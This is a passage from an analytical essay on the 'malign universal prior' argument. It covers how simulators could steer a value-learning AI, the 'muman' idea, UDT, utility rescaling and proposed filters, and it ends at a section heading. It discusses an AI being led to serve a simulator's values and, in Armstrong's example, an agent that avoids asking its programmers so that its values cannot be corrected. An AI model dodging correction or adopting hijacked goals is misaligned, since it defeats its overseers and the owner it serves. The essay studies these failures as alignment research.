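Nostalgebraist sees a general difficulty behind both points. If one candidate in a search understands the search well enough to steer it, the searcher could discard the other candidates and use that one alone. Christiano's argument therefore works only if using a prior and understanding it well enough to control it take different amounts of computing power.

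A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals it will use to decide whom to trust, and act accordingly, without building a copy of the government. In another commenter's puzzle, several people receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. Anyone good at geometry can work out who has enough information without modelling how those people think. The first commenter agreed that a prediction method that made perfect use of its computing power would leave no room for cleverer programs inside it, but the methods people build are not that efficient.

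Nostalgebraist was not persuaded, because treating the simulators' approximation as exact is safe only if small errors stay small. They might not here, since the approximation runs programs whose inhabitants use a coarser approximation, which runs further programs, and so on. Nostalgebraist compared this to the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which takes up almost no space but strongly affects the forces on the wing. The commenter agreed that this was the central issue and gave the example of chess programs, which have to model an opponent who is modeling them. Some of these programs treat moves deep in the search as random and still play well.

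The discussion then turned to reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle answers randomly when any definite answer would contradict itself. One participant argued that a civilisation whose message depends on the oracle's answer may only be able to send noise. Another replied that if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, so it remains open whether the gap exists where Christiano's argument needs it.

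Nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If every civilisation lives in some program and is trying to work out which one, the would-be simulators are vulnerable to the same deception. They might all reason that choosing to deceive others is in effect choosing to be deceived, and so not try to manipulate the prior. The attack is only worthwhile if some agents use the prior more naively than the simulators do, as a machine built to obey its prior would.

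### Running a simulator and reasoning about one

Much of this dispute assumes that the agent runs the program containing the simulators. If running it were necessary, an agent with an ordinary computer would be safe from the attack. Xu thought the difficulty of computing the prior might make the attack irrelevant in practice.

Kosoy thinks people mistake the danger for a symptom of Solomonoff's method because they study the problem through that method, which has unlimited computing power and runs every hypothesis. An agent with limited computing power cannot compute another universe in detail, but it can reason about such universes in general terms. The Holy One in Kosoy's story does this without simulating anyone.

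Christiano and Kosoy discussed the point in the comments on a different review of Xu's post. Christiano thought the universal prior's malignity was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argued that an agent that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computer very badly, because it could have used the same resources to be that smart. Deleting the hypothesis would only make the agent less capable. Kosoy answered that the agent infers what the attacker would do without running the attacker. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought the agent should learn directly whatever those other minds had learned about the world, instead of reasoning about them.

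This is a good answer for predicting pixels. A machine predicting where the bindweed will come up next gains nothing by thinking about another universe, because the same rough botany serves under either hypothesis. But for the same reason, the machine needs almost no extra computing power to keep the simulation hypothesis. It can use its ordinary model of the garden for every forecast and add one claim about who is computing the garden, which changes whose wishes it serves. Even if a limit on running time rules out running the simulators' universe as a program, a capable machine can still consider the possibility that such a universe exists.

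The machine loses detail by reasoning in general terms, as Wyeth stressed in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), before he came to think the argument plausible. Different simulators might intervene at different moments and in different directions, and a machine that can only approximate will struggle to work out what civilisations do in very old universes. It would then have little reason to expect any particular departure from normal physics. It would also have only a rough idea of what the simulators want. This weakens their influence but need not remove it, because a value learner averages over the utility functions it considers possible.

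Kosoy extends the problem to speed priors, which give less weight to slow programs, and to neural networks. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi likewise holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff's method. Both arguments are informal, and Kosoy says she is leaving the formal analysis for later. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post drew the opposite conclusion about real systems, arguing that the danger applies to hand-built designs in which a separate component works out where the agent probably is and the agent obeys its answer. The commenter thought an AI developed from a trained language model would be more likely to examine such an answer before acting on it, as people do.

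### What enough data can remove

Even if a limited agent can take simulators seriously, experience might teach it not to. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of errors on any deterministic computable sequence. From guarantees of this kind, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concludes that with enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff's in any computable world. An agent inside the prior can only exert influence by predicting differently from the best program, and it loses weight each time it does so, until in the long run it has no influence left. Designers would only have to give the predictor enough data before using it, but nobody can say how much is enough, because the bound on errors contains an uncomputable constant.

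The guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor is not computable. The guarantee therefore fails if the world contains a second such predictor, or if events depend on the predictor's output. In Wentworth's example, which is much like Putnam's proof, someone builds a copy of the predictor, uses it to find out what the original will predict, and makes the opposite happen.

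Less contrived cases occur whenever a prediction guides an action. The gardening machine predicts that a bed of lettuce will die, so it stops watering the bed, and the lettuce dies. The data then support the prediction that led to them.

An agent such as AIXI is always in this position, since what it sees next depends on what it does now. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports that nobody has found an invariance theorem for AIXI like the one for prediction, and that an unlucky or adversarial choice of universal machine can make it misbehave drastically. Wyeth explains that this can happen when the agent judges exploration too risky and so never collects the data that would show the risk to be imaginary. It still learns to predict the results of the actions it does take, so its designers could correct its other misconceptions by giving it suitable records to learn from.

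In a note added after he changed his mind, Wyeth describes Christiano's argument as an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. A machine that expects simulators to punish it for sparing the tomatoes will dig them up, so it will never find out that sparing them would have gone unpunished.

Wentworth expects the problem to disappear once researchers know how to describe agents that are part of the world they reason about. Wyeth also thinks a very small modification of AIXI could probably at least patch this shortcoming. He cites ongoing research on reflective oracles and on Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions. He thinks such an agent would most naturally plan by choosing the single next action with the highest predicted value, and he considers the properties of that design an important open problem.

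Christiano doubts that this would be enough. He thinks the problem would be identical if a reflective oracle replaced Solomonoff's method, and that a creature using mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior could be vulnerable even in a computable universe. A better theory of embedded agents might restore the guarantee for predictors whose output affects the world. But the guarantee would still only limit the total number of errors, and the simulators may need only one error at the wrong moment.

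### Decisions without feedback

Christiano replies to Wentworth that simulators can save their errors for important decisions on which nobody can get feedback. He also accepts that a malign prior does not matter if people can get feedback on every important decision and still have time to recover from a catastrophe.

Wentworth took up the idea but gave "feedback" a broader meaning. He argued that it depends on whether people can tell which decision is right. If they cannot do so for some class of decisions, and an agent inside the prior can recognise that class, nobody can create the training data that would remove the agent's influence. Christiano added that designers also have to find the relevant situations in time. Someone may be able to judge a decision after seeing it, but not survive the machine's first mistake. Many machines might also meet such situations at once.

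In the comments on Arbital, Christiano distinguishes two regimes. In the weak regime, the AI's beliefs about simulations cause a small number of errors, and people correct them, which limits the total damage. He calls even this a very hard constraint, because the errors can occur in every prediction system at once and last until a person intervenes. In the strong regime, the AI is very confident that it is in a simulation, say 99.999%, and could make tens of thousands of errors.

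The number of errors that a given confidence allows depends on how little probability it takes to change what the agent does. Suppose the plain hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the rest belongs to simulations that will depart from the real garden at various moments. Each time the agent expects a departure that does not happen, it drops the simulations that predicted it.

If the machine acts only on departures to which it assigns a probability above one half, every false alarm removes over half of the remaining weight. After at most 16 false alarms, the plain hypothesis is more probable. But if the machine acts on a probability as low as one in 1,000, as the AIXI in Nelson's scheme did, each false alarm may remove only a thousandth of the remaining weight. The machine could then make about 11,500 errors before it stopped.

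Christiano regards the strong regime as a failure of learning. By the hundredth time an AI has predicted that it is in a simulation and turned out to be wrong, it should have learned the general rule that it is not in one. He blames giving every observer equal weight, which makes a million simulated copies count a million times as much as one real machine. He argues that AIXI does not do this because it weighs every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. It might assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but not one with more than twenty nines.

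Christiano does not describe any of these simple predictors, and his conclusion depends heavily on how short they are. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the plain hypothesis was 262 bits longer than the simulation hypothesis, which put the probability of a simulation far above that limit. For Christiano to be right about that case, some program would have to predict the garden without simulators and without all the bits that the bridge rule adds.

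Yudkowsky questioned whether the belief would be an error. Suppose the AI gives in only if it correctly forecasts that distant superintelligences are running millions of copies of it. The superintelligences then have a reason to run those copies, and copies of an AI at an early stage of development take very little computation. The belief would then be true, and a correction process that only removes false beliefs would leave it in place. Yudkowsky wants a remedy that would still work if a million copies really existed and the AI could not tell itself apart from them.

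### Simulations that start again

The hope that an AI will learn from its false alarms assumes that simulation hypotheses become less probable as the departures from normal physics they predict fail to occur. Wyeth relied on this assumption in his earlier criticism, using Laplace's rule. By this rule, if something has failed to happen on all n occasions when it could have, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). After 98 decisions without a departure, the AI would expect one at the next decision with a probability of 1%, and after 9,998 decisions with a probability of 0.01%. Wyeth added the qualification that departures at moments with simple descriptions would keep more weight than others.

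*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a strategy from the cryptographer Wei Dai that gets around this. Some time after intervening in a simulation, the simulators can stop it and use the computing power for a new one. They start the new one from the current state of the real world, or of a simulation they have left alone, so its inhabitants remember no intervention.

Suppose simulations outweigh the real garden by 1,000 to 1, and half of them depart at each important decision. Without restarts, the odds are about even after ten decisions. With restarts, the simulators each time replace the half that departed, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 before the eleventh. The machine may remember a long series of decisions at which nothing strange happened, but this doesn't lower the odds, because every new copy can have the same memory.

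Wei Dai assumed for simplicity that both worlds have the same laws of physics and that each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. Wyeth argues that a trillion copies do not have a trillion times the weight of one under the universal prior, because a program generally needs about 40 more bits to single out one of them, which cancels the gain from their number.

He also has an answer to the restarts. To predict an intervention, a program has to specify when it will happen, and few moments have short descriptions. There are only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten bits, so among a million decisions, at least 99.8% need at least ten bits to specify. As the decisions accumulate, moments with short descriptions become rare, and the machine should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation where someone intervenes.

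Wyeth concedes that "eventually" may be a long time. A typical moment among a million takes about 20 bits to specify, and one among a billion takes only about 30. A simulation hypothesis with a lead of 17 bits (about 99.999% confidence) would lose that lead at most moments within a few hundred thousand decisions. A lead of 262 bits would outlast any number of decisions a machine could make. Wyeth expects that fear of simulators could influence an agent for many years, particularly around important moments, which tend to be easier to describe.

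Simulators may not need restarts to mislead a value learner, since they can do so without ever intervening. If the owner shouts at the machine for digging up her tomatoes, the shout does not change the odds that the machine is in a simulation, because a faithful simulation would contain the same shout. She can still stop the machine if she has a switch that works whatever the machine believes and she reaches it in time.

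## Why not knowing the utility function removes the protection of high stakes

An agent that already knows its utility function can defend itself against simulators without a switch or human feedback. Its choices usually matter far more if it is outside a simulation than inside one, so it can act as if it were outside, however probable the simulation seems. A value learner can lose this defence because it may judge what matters by a different utility function under each hypothesis.

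### When the agent knows its utility function

Suppose the gardening machine has become so capable that its next decision will settle the future of a million planets. It can turn them into gardens, as the owner wants, or leave them bare, as some simulators want. It knows that its utility function is the owner's. But it thinks there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation, where its decision affects only one simulated planet. If it does what the simulators want, they will let the garden on that planet keep growing. Otherwise they will shut it down.

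The stakes of a hypothesis are the amount of utility that depends on the agent's choice if the hypothesis is true. If a million planets are worth 1, the single planet is worth one millionth. Multiplying each stake by its probability gives

simulation: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099

plain: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The plain hypothesis counts about 10,000 times more, so the machine plants the gardens even though it is 99% sure it is in the other situation.

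The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the machine uses the same utility function under both hypotheses. It also assumes that the machine values a simulated garden no more than a real one, and a million gardens a million times as much as one, and that the simulators can offer nothing beyond the one planet. According to the commenter who raised the problem in the 2016 thread, ordinary hypotheses in general outweigh simulation hypotheses, despite their lower probability, as long as utility varies much less under the simulation hypotheses. In this example, the two would carry equal weight if the simulated stake were 1/99 of the real one.

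In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Matolcsi applies this reasoning to himself. He thinks that while he is writing about simulations he is probably in one, and that there is a decent chance its makers will end it by writing a message of thanks in the sky. Yet he would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because money is worthless to someone who is about to be switched off. He bets and acts almost entirely as if he were unsimulated. He also thinks the humans went wrong with their Oracle by asking it for probabilities, when they cared about probabilities weighted by the importance of the decision.

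Matolcsi allows that some simulations could be large, or that simulators with a huge universe could reward people there. As a first approximation, he still treats real decisions as much more important, because he expects unsimulated worlds to be larger in total than simulated ones. If simulators offered something large enough to change his mind, he would consider that a fair deal.

#### Updateless decision theory

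The machine can reach the same conclusion without estimating where it is. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that works best across all the situations in which its algorithm might be running, without first updating on evidence about which one it is in.

Suppose the machine's program runs once in the real world and 99 times in simulations. Every run receives the same camera images, so all hundred make the same decision. If they all plant gardens, the owner's utility function gains 1 from the real planets. If they all obey the simulators, it gains 99 × 0.000001 = 0.000099 from the simulated ones. The first policy is again about 10,000 times better. The simulators would need to run a million simulations to make the two policies equal, and they would then be offering the owner as many simulated gardens as she could have real ones.

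UDT fails to protect some agents that know their goals. The AIXI in Nelson's scheme maximizes only its own reward, and a simulator can supply or withhold all of it, so a simulated AIXI has as much at stake as a real one. Selfish people are in a similar position, and Matolcsi says he has no really good answer for them.

UDT can also go wrong through its prior. In a discussion of *in defense of open minded udt*, one worry is that a UDT agent with a broad prior will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A God who promises a large enough reward can outweigh the real world, and because the agent chooses its policy before updating, later evidence doesn't lower the weight it gave that God at the start. A commenter questions whether this problem is peculiar to UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian who begins with a strong belief that a God rewards people after death for avoiding apples, and otherwise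 never intervenes, will also never eat one. The commenter asks why a reasonable prior would not solve both cases. It might, but then the protection depends on the prior as well as on the decision theory.

### When the utility function depends on the hypothesis

The example's first assumption was that the machine uses the same utility function under both hypotheses. This is generally false for a value learner. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a version of Dewey's rule in which the probability of each utility function depends explicitly on which world the agent is in. Armstrong does this because a value learner's goals have to depend on the feedback it receives, which differs between worlds. But this also allows the owner's utility function to be correct in one world and a simulator's in another.

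In a variation of the example, the machine deciding about a million planets has to learn its utility function. Its designers have told it to serve whoever is ultimately responsible for the behaviour it sees in the garden. This is the owner if the plain hypothesis is true and the simulator if the simulation hypothesis is true.

The machine still gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 0.99, but the stakes are different. The simulator wants the real planets left bare, and that is why it runs the simulation. An unsimulated machine with the same program and the same evidence will make the same decision as the simulated one. So the decision settles the future of a million real planets by the simulator's utility function too, and both stakes can be 1:

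simulation: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

plain: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The simulation hypothesis now counts 99 times more, and the machine leaves the planets bare. It still pays attention to the unsimulated world, as it did when it knew its utility function, but it judges what happens there almost entirely by the simulator's values.

This example is also only an illustration, and it needs more assumptions than the first one:

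- Under the simulation hypothesis all the evidence about values points to the simulator, and under the plain hypothesis all of it points to the owner.
- The simulator's utility function covers the unsimulated world.
- The machine takes into account what its unsimulated counterpart will do, as an agent using UDT would.
- The owner and the simulator want opposite things, and no rival simulators pull the other way.
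- There is a common scale on which both stakes equal 1.

The result can change if any of these conditions fails. For example, if the simulator's utility function covers only the simulated planet, its stake may fall back to one millionth, and the plain hypothesis wins as before.

| Case | Simulation | Plain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known utility function | 0.99 × 0.000001 | 0.01 × 1 | Plain counts about 10,000 times more |
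| Learned, and the simulator cares about the real planets | 0.99 × 1 | 0.01 × 1 | Simulation counts 99 times more |
| Learned, and the simulator cares only about the simulated planet | 0.99 × 0.000001 | 0.01 × 1 | Plain counts about 10,000 times more |
| Learned, and the simulator's stake is 1/99 | 0.99 × 1/99 | 0.01 × 1 | Equal |

The owner can take little comfort from the third row, because the simulators that matter here are those that want something in other universes. A simulator that cared only about its own simulations would have no reason to try to influence machines elsewhere.

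The third assumption on the list is more doubtful. A machine that counts only what its own action causes would reason that, if it is simulated, it cannot affect the real planets. The stakes would then depend on what the simulator wants from the simulated machine for its own sake, which might be very little. A simulator could raise the stakes by tying some large event in its own universe to the machine's choice, but that would take more resources than just running a copy.

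#### Where the 99% comes back in

UDT doesn't help here because an updateless agent needs a utility function to choose a policy, even though it never uses the 99% in that choice. If the agent has to learn its utility function, some procedure must derive it from the agent's observations. A reply in the 2016 thread granted that UDT removes some of the difficulties, but added that every credible way of recovering a utility function still relies to some extent on a prior resembling the universal one.

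Christiano made a similar point in his later exchange with Kosoy. He thinks the only real hope of ruling out simulators is a decision-theoretic approach, in which the agent has a utility function, chooses actions by their expected utility, and uses induction only to work out how its decisions are connected to what it values. Simulators may then dominate the agent's predictions of its own experiences without dominating the things it considers valuable. But if designers define the utility function by applying induction to the agent's experiences, for instance to learn what a human wants, he thinks the agent is vulnerable to simulators again, whether or not its hypotheses contain bridge rules.

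If a machine with the fixed goal of growing tomatoes, wherever they may be, concludes that it is in a simulation, it changes its belief about where it is but values tomatoes as much as before. A second machine has the goal of doing what the person in its camera images wants, according to the best explanation of those images. Anyone who can supply that explanation can also supply the machine's goal. The machine could follow UDT perfectly from then on and still pursue the goal the simulator gave it.

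### A muman in the garden

The 2016 commenter described how this would look to an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning. An alien superintelligence called Mu leads the AI to believe that the apparent human is a "muman", a being whose true values are Mu's and who behaves like a human only to take over the learning process.

In the earlier example, three visits to the tomato bed multiplied the odds that the gardener cared most about tomatoes, and not flowers, by 27. Now compare a human who cares most about tomatoes with a muman imitating such a human. Both go to the tomato bed first on 90% of mornings, so three visits multiply the odds between them by

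(0.9/0.9)³ = 1

After 3,000 mornings, the factor is still 1. If the machine began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a muman, it will keep them. It will know in great detail what the woman appears to want, but it will treat this as a description of the muman's act. It could ask her whether she is human, but a muman would give the same answer as a human.

#### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

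This is an extreme case of a difficulty that exists even without simulators. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p. The reward function gives a value to each action in each state. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every state, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

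Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The very short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. This planner fits a gardener who loves tomatoes, one who hates them, or one who wants the planets left bare.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further watching could not help. That makes the problem worse than other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. Another disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, any number of environments may be too few.

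Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with its observations. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent follows.

One would expect simplicity to help, since a preference for short programs is what makes prediction possible. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it does not. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Any such pair has to contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour. Some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else, which puts them among the simplest. In the garden these would be:

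- a woman who has no preferences and simply follows her routine;
- a woman who values each action precisely because it is the one she takes;
- a woman who dislikes each action for that same reason, and always takes the action she likes least.

There is also an opposite twin for any sensible account of her. Define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

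−p(−R) = p(R)

Suppose the sensible account is that she wants tomatoes and pursues them with ordinary human competence. The twin account is that she wants the tomatoes dead and systematically does the opposite of what would kill them. Both accounts predict identical behaviour, and in a reasonable programming language the second takes only a few more bits than the first, because it adds two minus signs.

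The qualifier "reasonable" is needed because the choice of language is as unsettled here as it is for the universal prior. A language built for the purpose could make the sensible account the shortest. For this reason, Mindermann and Armstrong call their main propositions semi-formal. They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about the person's planner or reward function, which observation alone cannot provide.

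The muman fits their description of a person because it has a reward function, which is Mu's, and a planner, which is to imitate a human whenever a machine is learning from it. The first theorem guarantees that such a planner and reward function exist for every simulator. The theorem doesn't make the muman probable, and the argument about simple absurd pairs doesn't apply directly to the muman. Its probability comes from the simulation hypothesis it belongs to.

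Designers could give the machine the most natural normative assumption, that people are fairly good at getting what they want, but this may not exclude mumans either. It rules out the woman who always does what she likes least. But a muman that wins over a powerful machine by watering tomatoes every morning is extremely good at getting what it wants. The designers would also have to tell the machine that the person it should learn from is not acting on behalf of someone in another universe.

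### Stakes measured on different scales

Both stakes were 1 in the second calculation, but expected utility theory provides no common scale for the owner's stake and the simulator's. Multiplying every value in a utility function by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, doesn't change the preferences it represents. Adding doesn't affect how the stakes compare, because stakes are differences between values, but multiplying the values in one of the functions does.

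The choice of scale is harmless with a single utility function, because all the stakes grow or shrink together. In the first example, the plain hypothesis counts about 10,000 times more than the simulation hypothesis whether the planets are worth 1 or 1,000. With two utility functions, rescaling one of them can decide the outcome, even though it leaves the preferences unchanged. Dividing the simulator's utility function by 1,000 lowers the weight of the simulation hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.00099, so the plain hypothesis counts about ten times more. Multiplying it by 1,000 instead makes the simulation hypothesis count 99,000 times more.

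The decision depends only on the product of probability and utility, so multiplying a utility function by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying the probability of its hypothesis by 1,000. Two machines could have the same evidence, prior and candidate utility functions, yet one could serve the owner and the other the simulator because their designers chose different scales for those functions.

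A simple way to choose a scale is to stretch each utility function so that the worst available outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. This would justify the two stakes of 1, since the machine could either plant the gardens or leave the planets bare. But the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the owner gives gardens 10 and bare planets 0, and the simulator gives gardens 0 and bare planets 10. Now add a third option, blowing up the planets, to which the owner gives −990 and the simulator 5. The owner's values now span 1,000, so after stretching, the difference between gardens and bare planets is only 0.01 for her but still 1 for the simulator. Adding an option nobody was considering has reduced the owner's influence on the original decision by a factor of 100.

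The designers might try to avoid this by looking only at the options that matter and treating both utility functions equally on each pair of options. In general, they can't. Suppose a machine can plant nothing, flowers or tomatoes, and the values are

| | Nothing | Flowers | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulator | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The owner's and the simulator's utilities both differ by 1 between nothing and flowers, so treating them equally would require no rescaling. Between flowers and tomatoes, the owner's utilities differ by 1 and the simulator's by 2, so treating them equally would require halving the simulator's utilities. No single scale treats them equally in both comparisons.

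So the factor of 99 does not measure how badly a value learner would go wrong. A designer could choose a scale that favoured the owner, but would first need a way to tell which candidate utility function was hers. The argument from high stakes was attractive because an agent with one known utility function could use it without settling any of these questions, and that advantage is lost when the agent must learn its utility function.

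### Biased learning and threats

A value learner can also distort its own learning, and the remedies for that do not help against simulators. Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 50%. It can make either one cake or three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmers would answer "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and get a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths, and get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking.

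The agent can foresee which way its values will change and can act to prevent the change. Armstrong's first remedy, "conservation of expected ethics", works like Everitt and Hutter's remedy for wireheading. It forbids any action that would, on average, shift the agent's beliefs about the correct utility function. An agent that already knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already, so it has nothing to gain by not asking.

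An agent can satisfy this rule and still avoid learning which option is moral. Suppose it doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to make, but will find out before it acts, and that its programmers would tell it "the moral option is the hard one". Cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option, so the expected probability that each is moral stays at 50%, as the rule requires. Without the message, the agent can make three of whatever is easy and expect a utility of 1.5. With the message, it will make one of whatever is hard and get 1, so it will again avoid listening. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it also holds conditional on any fact, such as the fact that deaths are easy.

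An agent that believes in mumans can obey even the stronger rule without avoiding any question or steering anyone's answer. It gives the simulator's utility function a probability of 99% and expects to give it 99% tomorrow, whatever it does today. The rule prevents the agent from moving its probabilities in a chosen direction, but here they were wrong from the start.

Threats are different because they work on agents that know exactly what they want. In the discussion of Kosoy's story about the Holy One, a commenter was confident that no argument from metacosmology would make him stab his family. Kosoy asked him to imagine being highly confident that he is in a simulation, that the simulators will send them all to hell if he does not stab his family, and that if he does, his family will come back to life and they will all go to heaven. She pointed out that people already cut others open with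 scalpels to help them. In her example, the simulators change the man's beliefs about the consequences but not his values, and he would stab his family because he loves them.

Such an offer breaks the assumption that simulators control little, so high stakes no longer protect even an agent with a known utility function. The agent might still protect itself by refusing on principle. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant suggested that simulators would only simulate an agent if they expected to influence it. If so, they have no reason to simulate an agent that would ignore them, and the probability that it is in one of their simulations, given that it ignores them, is zero.

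Another participant could not see what "ignoring" would mean here. The agent's beliefs about the world include the simulators, and it needs those beliefs to choose an action. If it decided that its beliefs were adversarial, that would be another belief. The first participant answered that the agent should reason with logical counterfactuals, which ask what would follow if its own algorithm gave a different output, but acknowledged that nobody has a formal theory of them.

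Even if refusal works against threats, a value learner has nothing to refuse. An agent can only resist a demand if it recognises that the demand goes against what it wants. The machine in the garden has concluded that it was built to leave the planets bare, without receiving any demand to do so.

### The proposal to ignore simulators

A later participant in the 2016 thread thought there was a much easier solution. They argued that Mu can only interfere with the AIs it simulates. Those AIs will learn the wrong values, but an AI in the unsimulated world is watching a real human. If that AI behaves as though it is outside a simulation and refuses to think about Mu, it should recover the real human's values. On this view, Mu can only influence an unsimulated AI that chooses to think about it.

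This objection is correct about the garden. In the unsimulated world, nobody has tampered with the camera or the owner, and the machine has all the evidence it needs. If it gave the simulation hypotheses no weight when learning its utility function, the 99% would disappear from the calculation, leaving only the owner's utility function. A simulated copy would follow the same rule and learn from a puppet, but it would control only one simulated planet.

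The objector also wondered whether an agent that doesn't know its utility function is entitled to rule out the simulators, since they might be what it ought to care about. In the discussion of Xu's post, one commenter welcomed that possibility, arguing that an agent that wants its values to be right should learn from minds in many universes, and that the universal prior would let it do so without extra work. Someone conceded in reply that this might be an advantage for a moral realist, who believes that some values are correct regardless of what anyone wants. But the simulators with the most weight are those with short descriptions and a strong interest in steering other worlds, and neither quality makes them good judges of morality. Learning values from them also wouldn't help the owner, who wanted a machine to look after her garden.

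A reply in the thread answered the objection by pointing out that it is hard to specify what the AI should ignore. The objector accepted this at once, having overlooked that the approach needs a formal definition of the hypotheses to filter out. People can follow the instruction "assume you are not in a simulation" because they already have a rough idea of what a simulation is. The machine has a collection of unlabeled programs that all output the same camera images, so whoever writes the instruction has to define "simulation" as a property the machine can check for in a program.

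## What a formal filter would have to define

A filter is a formal rule that removes simulation hypotheses, or lowers their weight, before the agent learns or acts. Its designers must first decide which hypotheses it should target and why. If the agent believes in simulators because it made a mistake, the filter only has to catch that mistake. But if the agent reasoned correctly, the filter has to remove a belief that may be true, and the designers need some other reason for removing it.

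### Whether the persuaded agent is mistaken

In the case Yudkowsky raised on Arbital, distant superintelligences run a million copies of the machine, and the machine correctly predicts this. Everyone who knows the facts agrees that one machine exists in a garden and that a million computations feed the same images to the same program. The only open question is which of these the machine should think it is.

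If the agent gives every copy equal weight, it puts the probability of being in a simulation at 1,000,000/1,000,001. Details of the garden won't change this, because they are equally likely under either hypothesis.

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, rejects the equal weights and thinks calling the resulting beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. He also doubts that existing techniques would produce extreme confidence in the simulation argument.

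*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) weights the copies by program length instead of counting them. The naive formula it starts from gives the probability of being simulated as the number of simulated people divided by the number of all people. If the simulators live in our own universe, their computer is part of it too, so the shortest program that outputs a simulated person's mental states contains the same laws of physics as the shortest one for a real person. The two programs then differ mainly in their instructions for finding the right mind, and a million copies need not count a million times. The machine's near-certainty therefore comes from a rule its designers could have chosen differently, though nobody has proved either rule correct.

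Kosoy's explanation is that the argument persuades only from a certain point of view. In the discussion beneath Xu's post, a commenter asked whether Kosoy herself would believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology for long enough. If so, the commenter argued, she seemed to be on the simulators' side, and if not, a clever machine shouldn't believe it either. Kosoy answered that the Holy One has reason to think simulators are interested in her, but they have little reason to target a milkmaid. A milkmaid who did become convinced might believe in a different kind of simulation. An AI and its user might therefore never converge on the same beliefs.

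Suppose simulators run 1,000 copies of the gardening machine but compute the owner in enough detail to have experiences in only 10 of them. With equal weights, the machine assigns a probability of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, to being in a simulation, while the owner assigns 10/11, or 91%. If the simulators never compute the owner in that much detail, her probability is zero. The machine and the owner may already share all their evidence, in which case pooling it would not settle the disagreement. The designers could tell the machine to adopt the owner's probability, but then it would have to know who the owner is, which is what is in doubt.

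#### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to think the machine was simply right. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he credits several researchers he met at a conference with shifting his view, especially Sam Eisenstat, who found an explanation he understood.

On this account, Solomonoff's method does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its data might come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust, so it assigns a low probability to receiving data from a robot's sensors. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision makers makes such data more probable, and therefore gains weight.

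Wyeth compares this to an argument for God aimed at dualists, who believe the mind is separate from the physical world. The argument is that it would be a remarkable coincidence for you to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being created the universe and takes an interest in you, and you should find out what He wants. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff's method gives this argument more weight than people might, because the method also treats the coincidence as improbable.

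Wyeth concedes only part of Christiano's case. The simulators' universe fills up with intelligent life, so its laws provide a fairly short description of intelligence. A program for the plain hypothesis could use such a description to find a planet with an observer on it. Wyeth concludes that the bridge rule can't take many more bits to specify than the simulators' physics, and that a simulation hypothesis therefore has no drastic advantage. He adds that life in the simulators' universe probably has to evolve quickly, because late moments may take too many bits to specify, and that civilisations in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

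If Christiano or Wyeth has fully identified the problem, designers may not need a filter. They could correct how the machine weighs observers, or give it a theory that treats reasoners as part of the world, and the simulation hypotheses would lose their unjustified weight. But neither correction removes the million copies in Yudkowsky's case.

The philosophical argument that nobody can live inside a simulation doesn't protect the owner, even if it is right. *Universe creation on a computer* makes this argument on the grounds that a digital simulation of a universe does not bring that universe into being. But the gardening machine is itself a program, and simulators could run it on a real computer and feed it images without creating a garden or a woman.

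A filter that still works in Yudkowsky's case has to remove hypotheses that would direct the machine to the wrong person's wishes, whether or not those hypotheses are true.

### Four definitions and five cases

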